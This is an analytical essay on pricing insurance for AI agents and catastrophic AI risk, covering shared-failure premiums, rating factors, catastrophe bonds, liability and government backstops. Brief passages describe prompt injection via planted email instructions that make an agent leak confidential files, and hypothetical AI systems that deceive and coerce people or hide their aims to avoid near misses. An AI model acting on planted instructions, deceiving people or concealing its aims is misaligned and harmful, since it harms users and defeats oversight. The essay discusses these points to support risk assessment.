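The probability of a shared failure is the least certain number in the calculation, and it can change the price more than any other. The example insurer's three experts put it at 0.2%, 0.8% and 2%, which give premiums of about $15,200, $48,100 and $53,000. The two higher estimates differ by a factor of 2.5 but give similar prices, because both are above the 0.5% threshold. The premium is $16,100 at a probability of 0.4% and $47,100 at 0.6%.

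Setting capital by the average loss in the worst 0.5% of years removes this jump. The three premiums in the table become $14,600, $49,300 and $27,600. The premium still depends heavily on the disputed probability, but it now rises gradually as that probability increases.

Competition makes the problem worse. An insurer that charges $49,000 will pay out only about 20% of its premiums in claims in a typical year, so its customers may conclude that they are overpaying. A rival that believes the 0.2% estimate can take those customers by offering the same policy for $15,200, and it will look better run until the failure happens.

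### Which policies need the capital

The $49,000 is an average, and no firm in the portfolio should pay it. Only 300 of the 1,000 firms would make a claim after the shared failure, so the insurer holds nearly all of the capital to cover those firms. It can instead charge each firm for the capital that its own policy adds.

For one of the 300 exposed firms, expected claims are $10,000 for ordinary losses and another $10,000 for the shared failure (1% of the $1 million cap). Its policy adds $1 million to the loss in a failure year and about $990,000 to the capital the insurer needs, which costs $79,200 a year:

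$$\frac{10{,}000+10{,}000+79{,}200}{0.75}\approx\$132{,}300$$

Each of the other 700 firms adds $10,000 in ordinary claims and almost nothing to the capital the insurer must hold, so its premium is about $13,300. Together, the two prices bring in $49 million, the same as charging every firm the average. But an average price would invite adverse selection, because the 700 firms could find a much cheaper policy elsewhere.

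The capital that a policy adds also depends on which insurer sells it. Suppose one of the 300 firms asks a second insurer for a quote. That insurer has an identical portfolio, except that its 300 exposed customers depend on a different model provider. The new policy adds almost nothing to the capital the second insurer needs, because the two providers are unlikely to fail in the same year. The policy's price is therefore ($10,000 + $10,000) / 0.75, or about $26,700. The first insurer has to charge about five times as much for the same risk.

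Reinsurance can lower the price for the same reason. If a reinsurer holds capital against hurricanes and earthquakes, covering a $300 million AI failure may add little to the capital it needs. Zhu recommends quota-share reinsurance while claims data are thin. Under this arrangement, the reinsurer takes a fixed share of premiums and claims, so it shares the cost of any pricing mistake.

### A formula that multiplies everything

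Trout and colleagues propose a different formula for the premium:

$$\frac{\text{severity}\times\text{probability}\times\text{exposure}\times\text{system}\times\text{sector}\times\text{accumulation}}{1-\text{profit margin}}$$

The first three terms give the expected loss. The system factor adjusts for how the agent works and what safeguards it has, the sector factor for the industry that uses it, and the accumulation factor for losses that hit many policyholders at once. The formula has no separate term for expenses or the cost of capital.

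This works reasonably well for ordinary claims, but a fixed accumulation factor can't give the correct price for every firm. Suppose the 25% for expenses replaces the profit margin, and the first five terms come to the $10,000 of ordinary claims. The correct price then requires an accumulation factor of 9.9 for an exposed firm at the first insurer, 2.0 for the same firm at the second, and 1.0 for a firm that the failure can't affect. The 9.9 would also have to change whenever the first insurer gained or lost customers that use the same provider.

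Multiplying also gives the wrong discount for safeguards. Suppose an exposed firm adds a check that halves its ordinary claims but doesn't reduce its loss in a shared failure. Its premium should fall from $132,300 to $125,600, but the formula would cut it in half, to about $66,100. The insurer would collect far too little for the capital it still has to hold. It therefore has to calculate a charge for shared failures from the whole portfolio and add it to the price of ordinary claims.

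Trout and colleagues call their formula schematic and acknowledge that accumulation is its most uncertain part. They want specialist risk modellers to help insurers estimate it. A modeller could recalculate the factor for each firm, but that would mean doing the additive calculation and then converting the answer into a multiplier.

Xu and colleagues calculate the premium by adding a percentage margin to the expected loss, then adding a charge proportional to the tail average. But they take the tail average of each session's loss separately, so that average is the same whether the insurer has one customer using a model or 300.

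Simulations sometimes fix the whole markup in advance. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026), which simulates how firms adopt AI, uses a pricing multiplier of 2.95 to cover expected and stress losses, expenses and capital costs, and tests values from 2.65 to 3.25. A fixed multiplier makes it easier to compare simulated markets, but the example insurer's markup depends on the shared failure. Its premium is about 1.4 times expected claims without that failure and 3.8 times with a 1% chance of it.

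### What an exclusion saves

Excluding the shared failure brings the premium back to about $14,400. Trout and colleagues consider exclusion the most workable approach for now. They recommend excluding losses from failures of the underlying model, including outages, systemic defects and hallucinations.

Including hallucinations in the exclusion could also remove much of the ordinary cover. If a refund agent invents a rule and pays the wrong customer, the mistake may well come from the underlying model, even though only one firm loses money. The example insurer needs a narrower exclusion that applies only when the same fault causes losses at many firms.

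Any such exclusion is hard to apply. To find out whether the model or the customer's software was at fault, an investigator might have to rerun the agent's prompts on the bare model, inspect the data used to customize it, and check which documents the agent retrieved. Trout and colleagues expect few claims to be large enough to justify this work. They warn that without good logs, the exclusion only moves the uncertainty from the policy wording to the claims process.

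### Rating firms differently

A rating factor raises or lowers the price for firms with a particular characteristic. Trout and colleagues would rather measure a firm's AI use directly, for instance by counting its requests to a model, than infer it from revenue. Car insurers similarly use devices that record how much and how well people drive. The example insurer expects ordinary claims of 1 cent per task, and its price is about 1.4 cents per task, excluding the cost of the shared failure. It could charge a deposit at the start of the year and settle the difference at the end, when it knows how many tasks the firm ran.

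If an insurer charges by request, a firm might pay more after reducing its risk. For example, having another model check every payment might double the firm's requests, and so double its premium. Charging by completed task or by payment avoids this.

The sector an agent works in matters mainly because it affects how much a mistake costs. Trout and colleagues compare an agent in financial services, where an error may lead to regulatory action and lawsuits, with the same system managing a retailer's inventory.

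Permissions matter within a sector. Zhu's list of permissions to rate includes making payments, changing live systems, contacting outsiders, handling sensitive data and making important decisions. Trout and colleagues describe a simple test called the rule of two, which says an agent should have no more than two of three abilities: reading untrusted material, seeing private data, and communicating with outsiders or making important internal changes. If an agent has all three, an attacker could plant an instruction in an email and have the agent send back confidential files. Whether an agent passes this test would be an attractive rating factor because an insurer can check it from the agent's configuration, but no published claims data show how much it should change the price.

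Insurers also need to rate how well a safeguard works, because they learn little from knowing only that a firm has one. Some defences against prompt injection look for suspicious text, which a creative attacker can disguise. Others, such as CaMeL, keep the agent's instructions separate from the data it reads, which guarantees that certain attacks fail. Trout and colleagues argue that the stronger kind of defence should earn a larger discount. Even that kind would do little to prevent errors that don't involve an attack, such as an agent misreading a date.

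Multiplying rating factors can count the same risk twice. Suppose annual claims average $16,000 at firms whose agents can make payments and $4,000 at other firms, whatever their sector. The insurer has 500 financial firms, of which 400 allow payments, and 500 other firms, of which 100 do. Average claims are $10,000 overall, $13,600 at financial firms and $16,000 at firms that allow payments, so the factors appear to be 1.36 for finance and 1.6 for payments. Multiplying them gives $21,760 for a financial firm that allows payments, which is 36% more than the $16,000 that such firms average.

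Insurers with many claims avoid this by estimating all the factors together in one regression. The example insurer has 12 or 13 claims a year, too few to estimate even two factors well. Similarly, if the insurer tests an agent with its safeguards switched on, the failure rate already reflects them, so a further discount for the safeguards would count their benefit twice.

### How large discounts get

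According to Trout and colleagues, cyber insurers offer discounts of up to 25% for excellent security, including multi-factor authentication, intrusion detection software, and reliable backups. Nuclear insurers have long varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineering safety reports. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 40% is the gap between plants' premiums, and part of it may be a surcharge on the worst plants.

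The nuclear figure depends on closer inspection than most AI insurers can carry out. *Engineering for Safety*, a page by American Nuclear Insurers, describes on-site inspections by the insurers' own engineers. These add to the regulator's inspections and provide information for setting premiums. In property insurance, the Insurance Services Office scores American communities from 0 to 105.5 on how well they can fight fires, and insurers charge less where the score is higher. Trout and colleagues suggest a similar combined score for AI agents. Without claims data, the weight of each part would be a matter of judgement.

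A 25% discount on the example insurer's $14,430 premium is about $3,600. If selling and running the policy costs the same as before, the safeguards have to prevent about 36% of ordinary claims to cover the discount. For a firm exposed to the shared failure, the check that halved ordinary claims cut the $132,300 premium by only 5%, whereas a measure that reliably kept the shared failure from reaching the firm would save it about $119,000. The largest discount should therefore go to firms that can keep working safely when their provider's model goes wrong. These figures don't show whether discounts persuade firms to make such changes.

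### When nobody agrees on the probability

The simplest response to a disputed probability is to add a margin. If the example insurer uses its most pessimistic expert's estimate of 2% for the shared failure instead of the 1% average, the premium rises from about $49,000 to $53,000. The increase is small because the insurer was already holding capital for the failure. The uncertainty matters more for ordinary claims, where plausible frequencies of 0.4% to 2.6% imply premiums of roughly $5,000 to $29,000, even with the shared failure excluded. An insurer that charges the highest of these premiums is protected against most errors in its frequency estimate but will have few customers.

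Early nuclear insurers charged a large margin that they could refund later if losses stayed low. A 1973 policy endorsement by Mutual Atomic Energy Liability Underwriters for Duke Power set a premium of $45,992, of which $32,396, or 70%, was refundable "reserve premium". A timeline by American Nuclear Insurers records an early refund. An AI insurer could do the same for ordinary claims, so that customers would not permanently overpay if the pessimists were wrong. It could not refund most of the capital charge, which goes to investors each year, but a growing reserve would gradually reduce the capital it needed from them.

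Lower limits reduce the capital charge. If the example insurer capped its payment for a shared failure at $100,000 per firm instead of $1 million, the average premium at a 1% probability would fall from $49,000 to $16,900. Customers would then bear most of the loss themselves. Nuclear insurers began with lower limits and raised them in steps, from a maximum of $74 million in the industry's early years to $160 million after the Three Mile Island accident, according to the same timeline.

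Shorter policies limit how long a wrong price can last. At the pace METR measured, the tasks agents can complete become about ten times as long during a one-year policy, but only about 1.8 times as long during a three-month one. But the insurer then pays for renewal four times a year, and the customer loses some of the certainty it was paying for. For example, an insurer that learns of a dangerous flaw in March can refuse to renew in April, when the customer most needs cover.

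The insurer can also keep a one-year policy and reprice it when something specific changes, such as the model, the number of tasks or the agent's permissions. Trout and colleagues propose quarterly tests, with time to fix any problems before the insurer changes the premium or declines to renew. *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight* (Snape, 2026) reports a warning from the insurance broker Lockton that autonomous transactions could lead insurers to change how they select and price risks, as human safeguards become less effective. Repricing works best for changes the customer controls. If a provider updates its model without warning, the customer pays a higher premium because of a decision it didn't make.

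Many insurers have refused the risk. Ross (2026), writing for S&P Global, cites a Financial Times report that AIG and Great American asked regulators to let them limit their liability for AI. American regulators have approved over 80% of AI exclusion forms so far, according to Trout and colleagues. The law firm Fenwick finds that insurers' AI terms more often exclude losses than explicitly cover them. Refusal can be reasonable for the shared failure, where the fair price may be more than customers will pay. It is harder to justify for ordinary mistakes, which the example insurer can cover for about $14,400 a firm.

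### What insurers charge today

No insurer appears to have published a price for covering AI agents. Insurance Journal's article on Cowbell's AI liability policy gives no premium. Insurance Thought Leadership describes the total premium for dedicated AI liability cover as "immaterial".

This is partly because insurers that sell on a non-admitted basis, as Cowbell will, generally do not have to file their prices with American state regulators. Mainstream insurers do have to file their exclusions, so the public record shows much more about the AI risks insurers refuse than about what they charge for the risks they accept.

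Limits are easier to find. In January, Armilla AI (2026) raised its aggregate limit, the most it will pay one organization in total, to $25 million. Its cover includes autonomous agents, and the Lloyd's underwriters behind it include Chaucer, Axis Capital and Convex. Trout and colleagues put the highest limits on standalone policies at $50 million, which they consider 10 to 100 times too small for the largest corporate users. They also call the policies expensive and often narrow, even though Trout's company sells them. They believe limits in the billions are achievable by 2030.

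If 300 customers each had a $25 million limit and one faulty model exhausted all of them, the insurer would owe $7.5 billion.

Some rating factors are public too. George Lewin-Smith, chief executive of Testudo, told Ross that the company can produce a quote within an hour, based on which model provider the customer uses, how it uses AI and its wider business. An hour is too short to test an agent, but knowing the provider is useful if Testudo also counts how many of its other customers depend on the same one. Cowbell has added three AI factors to the eight it already used to rate firms. Neither company has published how much any of these factors changes the premium.

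## Paying for catastrophes too large for private insurers

Even if the example insurer knew the exact chance of every loss, it could sell only as much cover as it had money to pay for. A 0.1% annual chance of a $500 billion loss has an expected cost of $500 million a year. A few large AI developers could afford that, but no insurer could pay the $500 billion if the loss occurred.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) estimates that one company can buy at most about $20 billion of cover, spread over several policies. American property and casualty insurers have about $1.1 trillion of surplus, but Trout roughly estimates that it backs $30–45 trillion of cover for houses, cars and everything else. AI developers have much less cover than $20 billion. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million, according to CSIS, and Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement from its own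 funds. After talking to insurers, Trout expected that a few might sell a developer a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover for a premium of 6–10% of the limit, and that hardly any would sell much more than $500 million.

Governments can pay more than insurers, but if an AI catastrophe killed everyone, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. Charging developers for that risk could only help by making them more careful beforehand. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, accepts that such a charge is really a tax.

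### Where a firm's incentive stops

Suppose a developer has $10 billion of assets and a 1% chance this year of causing a $100 billion loss. Society's expected loss is $1 billion, but the developer can't pay more than it owns. If *p* is the probability, *L* the loss and *A* the developer's assets, its own expected loss is

$$p\times\min(L,A)=0.01\times\$10\text{ billion}=\$100\text{ million}$$

A safeguard that costs $200 million and halves the probability of a catastrophe would prevent $500 million of expected losses but save the developer only $50 million, so a developer that considered only its own money would skip it. A safeguard that cuts the loss from $100 billion to $20 billion would save the developer nothing, because the developer would go bankrupt either way.

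In 2025, Trout thought that a $20 billion bill would probably bankrupt the smaller developers and might bankrupt OpenAI, but not Google or Microsoft. The leading developers are far larger now, so the incentive extends to larger losses, but a large enough catastrophe would still exceed its limit. This calculation leaves out executives' concern for their reputations and other people's lives. But the developers that move fastest may be the ones that most underestimate the danger.

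### A mutual owned by developers

A mutual is an insurer owned by its policyholders. If the leading AI developers formed one, they would pay into a common fund to cover each other's catastrophic losses, and their own engineers could help estimate the risk. Trout and colleagues find this promising, partly because the members could share the cost of safety research that benefits all of them.

American nuclear operators already have a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. Its members must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice. Trout (2024) notes in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that the institute has real power. When one utility ignored its warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and the regulator, which led to the firing of the chief executive and chief operating officer.

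How much a mutual would encourage care depends on how it sets premiums. Suppose five developers like the one above share a $20 billion fund and owe nothing beyond it. If one of them installs the $200 million safeguard, the fund's expected payments fall by $100 million. If all five pay the same premium, that developer saves only a fifth of this, $20 million, which is less than it would have saved with no insurance. If each premium is based on the member's own risk, the developer saves the full $100 million, but that is still only half of what the safeguard costs. The mutual would therefore have to rely on inspections and peer pressure as well to get members to install it.

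Five members are also too few to spread the risk widely. A $20 billion fund would require $4 billion from each, and an AI catastrophe would probably reduce the value of all five companies just as the mutual needed more money from them.

Trout doubts that developers will form a mutual without pressure, and proposes a law that would make a few leading developers buy at least $2 billion or so of cover for named catastrophes and bar them from buying it from their own subsidiaries. Ordinary insurers would probably not sell that much, so the developers would have a strong reason to insure each other. If they failed to agree, the government could force insurers into a pool, which would charge more. The required $2 billion would pay for 2% of the loss in the example. Trout's employer might gain from such a law, though it didn't fund the paper.

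### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers already use catastrophe bonds to pass some hurricane and earthquake risk to investors. The investors put money into a trust and receive a high rate of interest, called the coupon. If a defined disaster happens, the trust pays the money to the insurer. Otherwise the investors get it back.

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that AI developers issue catastrophe bonds. It assumes investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would want four to six times that amount in addition, which makes the coupon 10–14%. If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, the bonds would raise $350–500 million, enough to cover at most 0.5% of a $100 billion loss.

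Investors would estimate the risk with help from an independent safety index, and developers with better scores would pay lower coupons. AI Frontiers expects this to create strong incentives, but a developer that pays $10 million a year can't save more than $10 million a year by becoming safer. Even if the market grew tenfold, as AI Frontiers hopes, a developer could save at most about $100 million a year.

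The bond also needs a trigger, the condition that releases its money. Waiting for a court to award damages would be accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, would release the money faster, but it is hard to choose one that reliably indicates a catastrophe. The bond could also pay out when losses across the whole industry pass a threshold. This avoids arguments over which developer was at fault, but makes each developer pay for the others' carelessness.

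### What a bond price could reveal

Supporters of catastrophe bonds also hope to learn from the price how risky investors think AI is. But the coupon combines the loss that investors expect with the extra return they demand for taking the risk. In the past, that extra return has been roughly two to five times the expected loss, though AI Frontiers gives an upper figure of six. If the extra return is two to six times the expected loss, a 12% coupon could mean an expected loss anywhere from 1.7% to 4% a year.

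Even that range is probably too narrow. Past multiples depend on catastrophe models' estimates of expected losses, and there is no accepted catastrophe model for AI. An AI catastrophe would also probably cause technology shares to fall, so investors who own those shares would want more compensation than they do for hurricane risk. The coupon could therefore be high even if investors thought a catastrophe was unlikely.

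The bond's price would also reflect only the chance that its trigger is met. If the bond paid out after a court judgment, investors would have to guess how judges would rule. The chance of human extinction would hardly affect the price, because no investor would survive to bear the loss.

AI Frontiers argues that if the bonds failed to sell at plausible prices, the risk might be higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But they might equally fail to sell because the trigger was vague or few investors understood the product. Broader conditions in the insurance market can also prevent sales. Evans (2026), in *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time*, blames these conditions for the absence of new cyber catastrophe bonds under the main American rule for private sales from January to early September 2026, so that absence was not a sign of growing danger from hackers.

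Steady bond prices can also mislead. The investment manager Man Group considers existing cyber bonds well structured to withstand the turbulence around Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Willard (2026), in *Existing cyber cat bonds structured to withstand Claude Mythos turbulence*. If Man Group is right, a steady price may reflect the bonds' terms more than the risk from the model.

Trout and colleagues are also sceptical, because developers know far more than investors and the bonds could not be sold without an expensive risk assessment. The bonds' price would then largely reflect that assessment. The difference between the coupons on two developers' bonds with identical triggers would be more informative, since investors' general dislike of AI risk should affect both about equally. But that would require many more bonds than anyone has proposed issuing at first.

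### Making developers liable

Liability rules can also determine who pays for a catastrophe. Trout proposes making developers' liability for AI catastrophes strict (victims need not prove carelessness), exclusive (victims can sue only the developer) and limited (the law caps the total). Developers would have to carry insurance, so insurers would estimate the risk.

Trout argues that bankruptcy already caps what developers can lose, so a liability cap favors them less than it appears to. A $20 billion cap with compulsory insurance would double the amount at stake for the developer with $10 billion. If its premium reflected its risk, the $200 million safeguard would save it $100 million instead of $50 million.

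This argument works only if the cap is higher than the developer's assets. For a developer worth $500 billion, a $20 billion cap would cut the same safeguard's saving from $500 million to $100 million. Trout says the cap should be well above what developers could pay, and mentions $200 billion as a level beyond which a higher cap would reduce AI development without making it more careful. But insurers can't provide anything close to $200 billion, so for the richest developers, a cap high enough to preserve the incentive would be too high to insure.

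Another option, which Friedman (2025) proposes in Lawfare, is to make AI firms collectively liable for catastrophic damages so that they have a reason to monitor each other. If the other four developers in the example had to help pay, victims could recover up to $50 billion instead of $10 billion. But careful firms would then pay for damage caused by a careless one, and monitoring would help only if they could make that firm change.

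### Charging for near misses

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2024) argues that courts should charge developers for catastrophes their AI systems could have caused but didn't. He imagines a system that deceives and coerces people into joining a clinical trial and injures 100 of them, doing each $100,000 of harm. A jury finds that using the system created a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $2 billion. The developer would pay that $2 billion in punitive damages, split equally among the victims, so each would receive $20 million on top of $100,000 in compensation. This would make the developer pay for the catastrophic risk while it still had the money.

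When some injuries reveal more about the catastrophic risk than others, Weil would divide the punitive damages with a formula, set out in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

$$S=N\times\frac{C_P}{C_T}\times\frac{E_P}{E_A}$$

*S* is one victim's punitive damages, *N* is the expected catastrophic harm, *C<sub>P</sub>* is the victim's own loss, and *C<sub>T</sub>* is the total expected harm that the developer could afford to compensate. *E<sub>P</sub>* measures how much the catastrophic risk would fall if the developer took precautions against this victim's injury, and *E<sub>A</sub>* is the average of *E<sub>P</sub>* across all such injuries. The last fraction keeps a developer from escaping punitive damages by preventing only embarrassing accidents that have little to do with catastrophes.

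The formula works poorly when near misses are rare. Suppose the system had only a 10% chance of injuring the 100 people. They suffered $10 million of harm, but the expected harm was only $1 million, so the formula sets total punitive damages at $20 billion, which could itself bankrupt a developer. Weil also suggests using the actual harm as *C<sub>T</sub>*, which brings the total back to $2 billion. But a developer with a 10% chance of paying $2 billion has an expected payment of only $200 million for a $2 billion risk.

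American law is another obstacle. Courts usually require malice or recklessness for punitive damages and dislike awards that are a high multiple of the compensation. Here the multiple would be 200. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could change these rules. Trout objects that this would upend a large body of law, that informative near misses may be hard to find, that courts' estimates of the risk would vary wildly, and that developers might spend money on better lawyers instead of safety. Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk needs such an estimate, and that a jury would at least know how a particular system had failed.

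In a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil concedes that developers might remove the warning signs without reducing the catastrophic risk much. This is a serious problem for misalignment, because a system that hides its aims until it can do great harm may never produce a near miss. Weil still proposed the same basic plan in a talk announced by Harvard College (2026), combining punitive damages with strict liability and insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities.

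### Government backstops

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 divides the cost of an American nuclear accident into layers. Ordinary insurers pay roughly the first $500 million. The owners of all the country's reactors then share up to about $13 billion, which they pay only after an accident. The government is responsible for anything beyond that, according to Trout and colleagues. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) notes that the operator's liability is capped at the maximum insurance available to the industry. In a $100 billion accident, the insurers and reactor owners would cover about $13.5 billion. The Paris Convention, an international treaty on nuclear liability, also has three layers, with at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from national insurance and €300 million from a group of states, according to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026).

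The American system has made a modest profit for the government, but no accident has caused losses close to the level at which the government would have to pay, so the profit is weak evidence that the fees were high enough. The fees were also crude, because the government calculated them by multiplying a plant's maximum power output by a fixed number. An operator couldn't lower its fee by running the plant more safely.

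The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 promised that the US government would pay part of insurers' losses from a large terrorist attack. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers had begun to exclude terrorism from their policies. Airlines and builders could no longer meet the insurance requirements in their bank loans, which grounded flights and stopped major construction projects. The act brought insurers back. The government charges them no premium in advance, and Trout and colleagues call the program a "straight subsidy" and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. Under Price-Anderson, by contrast, reactor owners pay for each other's accidents before the government does, which gives them a reason to keep each other safe.

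Trout proposes that anyone training an AI model above a set size pay the government a risk-based fee for each training run, and that the government cover catastrophic losses. If the fee matched the expected loss, the $200 million safeguard would save the example developer the full $500 million, so it would be worth buying.

The government would base the fee on a survey of experts, including the developers. To encourage honest answers, it would pay a bonus for answers that are more common than the experts predicted, a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Suppose the experts predict that 10% of them will put the chance of a disaster above 1%, and 25% do. That answer scores ln(25/10), or about 0.92. The opposite answer, which 75% gave but 90% were expected to give, scores ln(75/90), or about −0.18. Trout would leave out a developer's own answer when setting its fee, though the developer could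 still exaggerate its rivals' risks. A bigger weakness is that the method rewards honesty rather than accuracy, so if the experts all share a mistake, the fee will include it.

Some of the fees would go to safety research that several developers want. If four developers each gave $1 million to a project, the matching formula would raise the total to $16 million, while $4 million from a single developer would not be matched.

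### CSIS's proposal and the case against it

CSIS wants Congress to prepare a backstop modelled on Price-Anderson but to wait for better incident data before putting it into effect. Developers and insurers would bear the first losses, the industry would share the next layer, and the government would pay last. CSIS mentions roughly $500 million for the first layer and the low tens of billions for the second. It credits these figures to Trout and colleagues, who call the proportions in their diagram illustrative.

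The law would have to define in advance which failures count, how large the losses must be, and who certifies the event. CSIS points to the drug company Merck, which spent years fighting its insurers over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion of losses from a 2017 cyberattack. CSIS's suggested trigger, "a defined category of foundation model failure", could lead to a similar fight, because a model that a criminal uses to attack a power grid may have worked exactly as the criminal wanted and so might not count as having failed.

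The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think fears that AI will be uninsurable are exaggerated, and they expect a private market to develop as it did for cyber risk. CSIS replies that if they are right, the backstop will never pay out and will cost nothing. This understates the backstop's cost. A free promise to cover $100 billion, with a 0.1% chance of payment each year, is worth $100 million a year to the companies it protects, even if it never pays out. It can also make those companies less careful before anyone makes a claim.

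Weil's more basic objection is that Price-Anderson moves the largest losses from the industry to the public. That might be tolerable for nuclear power, because regulators know how to make reactors safe, but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe. Weil therefore wants developers to bear the largest losses themselves or insure against them privately. If that makes some projects too expensive, Weil would let those projects stop and would subsidize useful AI directly.

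Trout and colleagues reply that the government will end up paying after a catastrophe whatever it says beforehand. If it agrees the terms in advance, it can demand better security, more information and premiums in return. This is a good argument for agreeing terms in advance, but not for undercharging. A risk-based fee would let the government compensate victims while still making developers pay for the danger they create, which answers much of Weil's objection. CSIS's proposal has no such fee for the government's layer of coverage.

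Congress could learn more about how large that layer should be without promising any money. The federal government already requires insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) argues that it should also require them to price the most severe AI risks.

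## When premiums give firms a reason to improve security

Insurance can make a firm more careful or less careful, depending largely on whether the price reflects the care it takes. The economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker worked out why in a 1972 paper, which the economics blog Healthcare Economist summarizes. A firm with income *I* faces a possible loss *L*. It spends *e* on precautions, which lower the probability of the loss, *p*(*e*). Without insurance, it chooses *e* to maximize

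$$[1-p(e)]\,U(I-e)+p(e)\,U(I-e-L)$$

where *U* measures how much the firm values each level of income. Now suppose it buys insurance that leaves it *s* better off after a loss and costs *s*π(*e*) in a year without one. It then maximizes

$$[1-p(e)]\,U\big(I-e-s\,\pi(e)\big)+p(e)\,U(I-e-L+s)$$

The insurance payout narrows the gap between a firm's good and bad years, which gives the firm less reason to take care. But if the price of insurance, π, falls as the firm takes more care, its precautions also save it money on premiums, which gives it more reason to take them. An insurer that can't observe the precautions can't lower the price for them, so in that case insurance usually only discourages care.

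### A $15,000 control

Suppose one of the example insurer's customers can pay $15,000 a year for a control that halves its ordinary losses, such as a system that reviews every destructive action before the agent takes it. The insurer expects to pay $10,000 a year in claims for this firm. Assume that these claims cover 28% of the firm's losses from its agents, and that the firm bears the rest because of the deductible, the limit and uncovered costs. The firm's total losses then average about $35,700 a year, of which it bears about $25,700.

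The premium, excluding the shared failure, is $14,430, so a 25% discount is worth about $3,600. The table shows the control's yearly value to the firm in dollars.

| | No insurance | Fixed premium | 25% discount |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Own losses avoided | 17,900 | 12,900 | 12,900 |
| Premium saved | 0 | 0 | 3,600 |
| Cost of the control | −15,000 | −15,000 | −15,000 |
| **Net gain** | **2,900** | **−2,100** | **1,500** |

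A firm that looks only at its average costs would buy the control if it had no insurance, skip it if its premium were fixed, and buy it if it got the discount. The discount covers less than a quarter of the control's cost. It changes the firm's decision only because what the control saves the firm in other ways nearly covers the cost.

The discount changes the firm's decision only for controls that cost between $12,900 and $16,500. The firm would buy a cheaper control without the discount and turn down a more expensive one even with it.

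More generous insurance would make the same discount less effective. If the policy covered 80% of the firm's losses and the premium rose in proportion, the control would save the firm about $3,600 in uninsured losses and $10,300 in premium. The total, $13,900, is less than the control costs, so the firm would skip it.

### When the insurer cannot see the security

The control also saves the insurer $5,000 in expected claims. After giving the customer $3,600 of that, the insurer has $1,400 left to check that the control exists and works. A tailored test like the one in the earlier example would cost $5,000, more than three times that amount.

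*The Evolution of Cyberinsurance* (2006) describes tying a firm's premium to the care it is observed to take as a well-known answer to moral hazard, but notes that insurers have to invest in observing that care and may need to keep revising their methods. For AI agents, they may have to revise them after every major model update.

In *Competitive Cyber-Insurance and Internet Security* (2010), Shetty and colleagues modelled competing insurers that can't observe users' security at all. Each user's chance of damage depends on its own security and everyone else's. In most versions of the model, no insurance market forms. Where one does, policies cover only a small part of the damage, and security is worse than it would be without insurance.

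Pal (2012), in *Cyber-Insurance in Internet Security*, models a single insurer, such as a government agency, that knows neither how risky its customers are nor how careful they will be. The best policies in this model give only partial cover, so that customers still have a reason to protect themselves. Customers with more connections to others have higher deductibles, though each extra connection raises the deductible by less than the one before. The market works only if insurance is compulsory, because otherwise some customers would leave it.

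Partial cover also provides much of the incentive in the $15,000 example, because the control saves the firm $12,900 of its own money whether or not the insurer sees it.

### When one firm's weakness endangers others

Suppose the control also prevents $5,000 a year of losses at other firms, perhaps by stopping a hijacked agent from sending malicious instructions to the firm's business partners. The control is then worth $22,900 a year in total, but the firm and its insurer gain only $17,900 of that. If the control cost $20,000 a year, the firm would not buy it even if the insurer passed on every dollar it saved.

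A single insurer covering all the firms would do slightly better. It would save $1,400, the insured share (28%) of the extra $5,000, so it could justify a control costing up to $19,300. That is still less than $20,000 because the other firms bear most of their own losses.

Shetty and colleagues also modeled competing insurers with perfect information, which could require a level of security in each policy and enforce it at no cost. Policies then covered the whole loss and users were better off. But in most versions of the model, security was still worse than without insurance, because competing insurers gain nothing by requiring security that mainly protects their rivals' customers.

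Marc Lelarge and Jean Bolot are more optimistic. They found that insurance can encourage organizations to protect themselves. As *Internalization of Externalities in Interdependent Security* (2017) points out, their result assumes there is no moral hazard, and they don't explain how an insurer could eliminate it in practice. Pal and Golubchik (2011), in *Pricing and Investments in Internet Security*, make a similar point about the information that insurers and customers share in Lelarge and Bolot's work. Shetty and colleagues gave their insurers perfect information and still got a bad result, so good information alone isn't enough to ensure that insurance improves security.

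Lelarge and Bolot are in the minority. *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (2022), a survey of this research, reports that in most papers insurance adds no incentive for self-protection, and that firms may buy insurance instead of security. According to the survey, this may justify fines and rebates, compulsory insurance, or minimum security spending. All of these results come from models, though, so their reliability depends on what the models assume firms and insurers know.

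### Discounts and conditions of cover

An insurer can also refuse to cover a firm that lacks a particular control. Woods and Simpson (2018), in *Monte Carlo methods to investigate how aggregated cyber insurance claims data impacts security investments*, cite evidence that an applicant's security affects whether it can get cyber insurance, and that it may get a discount for adopting controls the insurer specifies.

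If the insurer requires the $15,000 control but gives no discount, the firm is $2,100 a year worse off than under the same policy without the condition. A firm that needs insurance, for instance because a large client insists on it, will probably accept that. But if another insurer sells the same policy without the condition, the firm can save $2,100 by switching. With the 25% discount, the firm is instead $1,500 better off with the stricter insurer.

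Even a discount large enough to make the control worthwhile works only if managers estimate the firm's own losses correctly. Suppose they think those losses are half as large as they really are. The control then seems to save the firm $10,000, made up of $6,400 in its own losses and the $3,600 discount, and the managers turn it down. Making the control a condition of coverage would still get it installed, provided the managers wanted the insurance.

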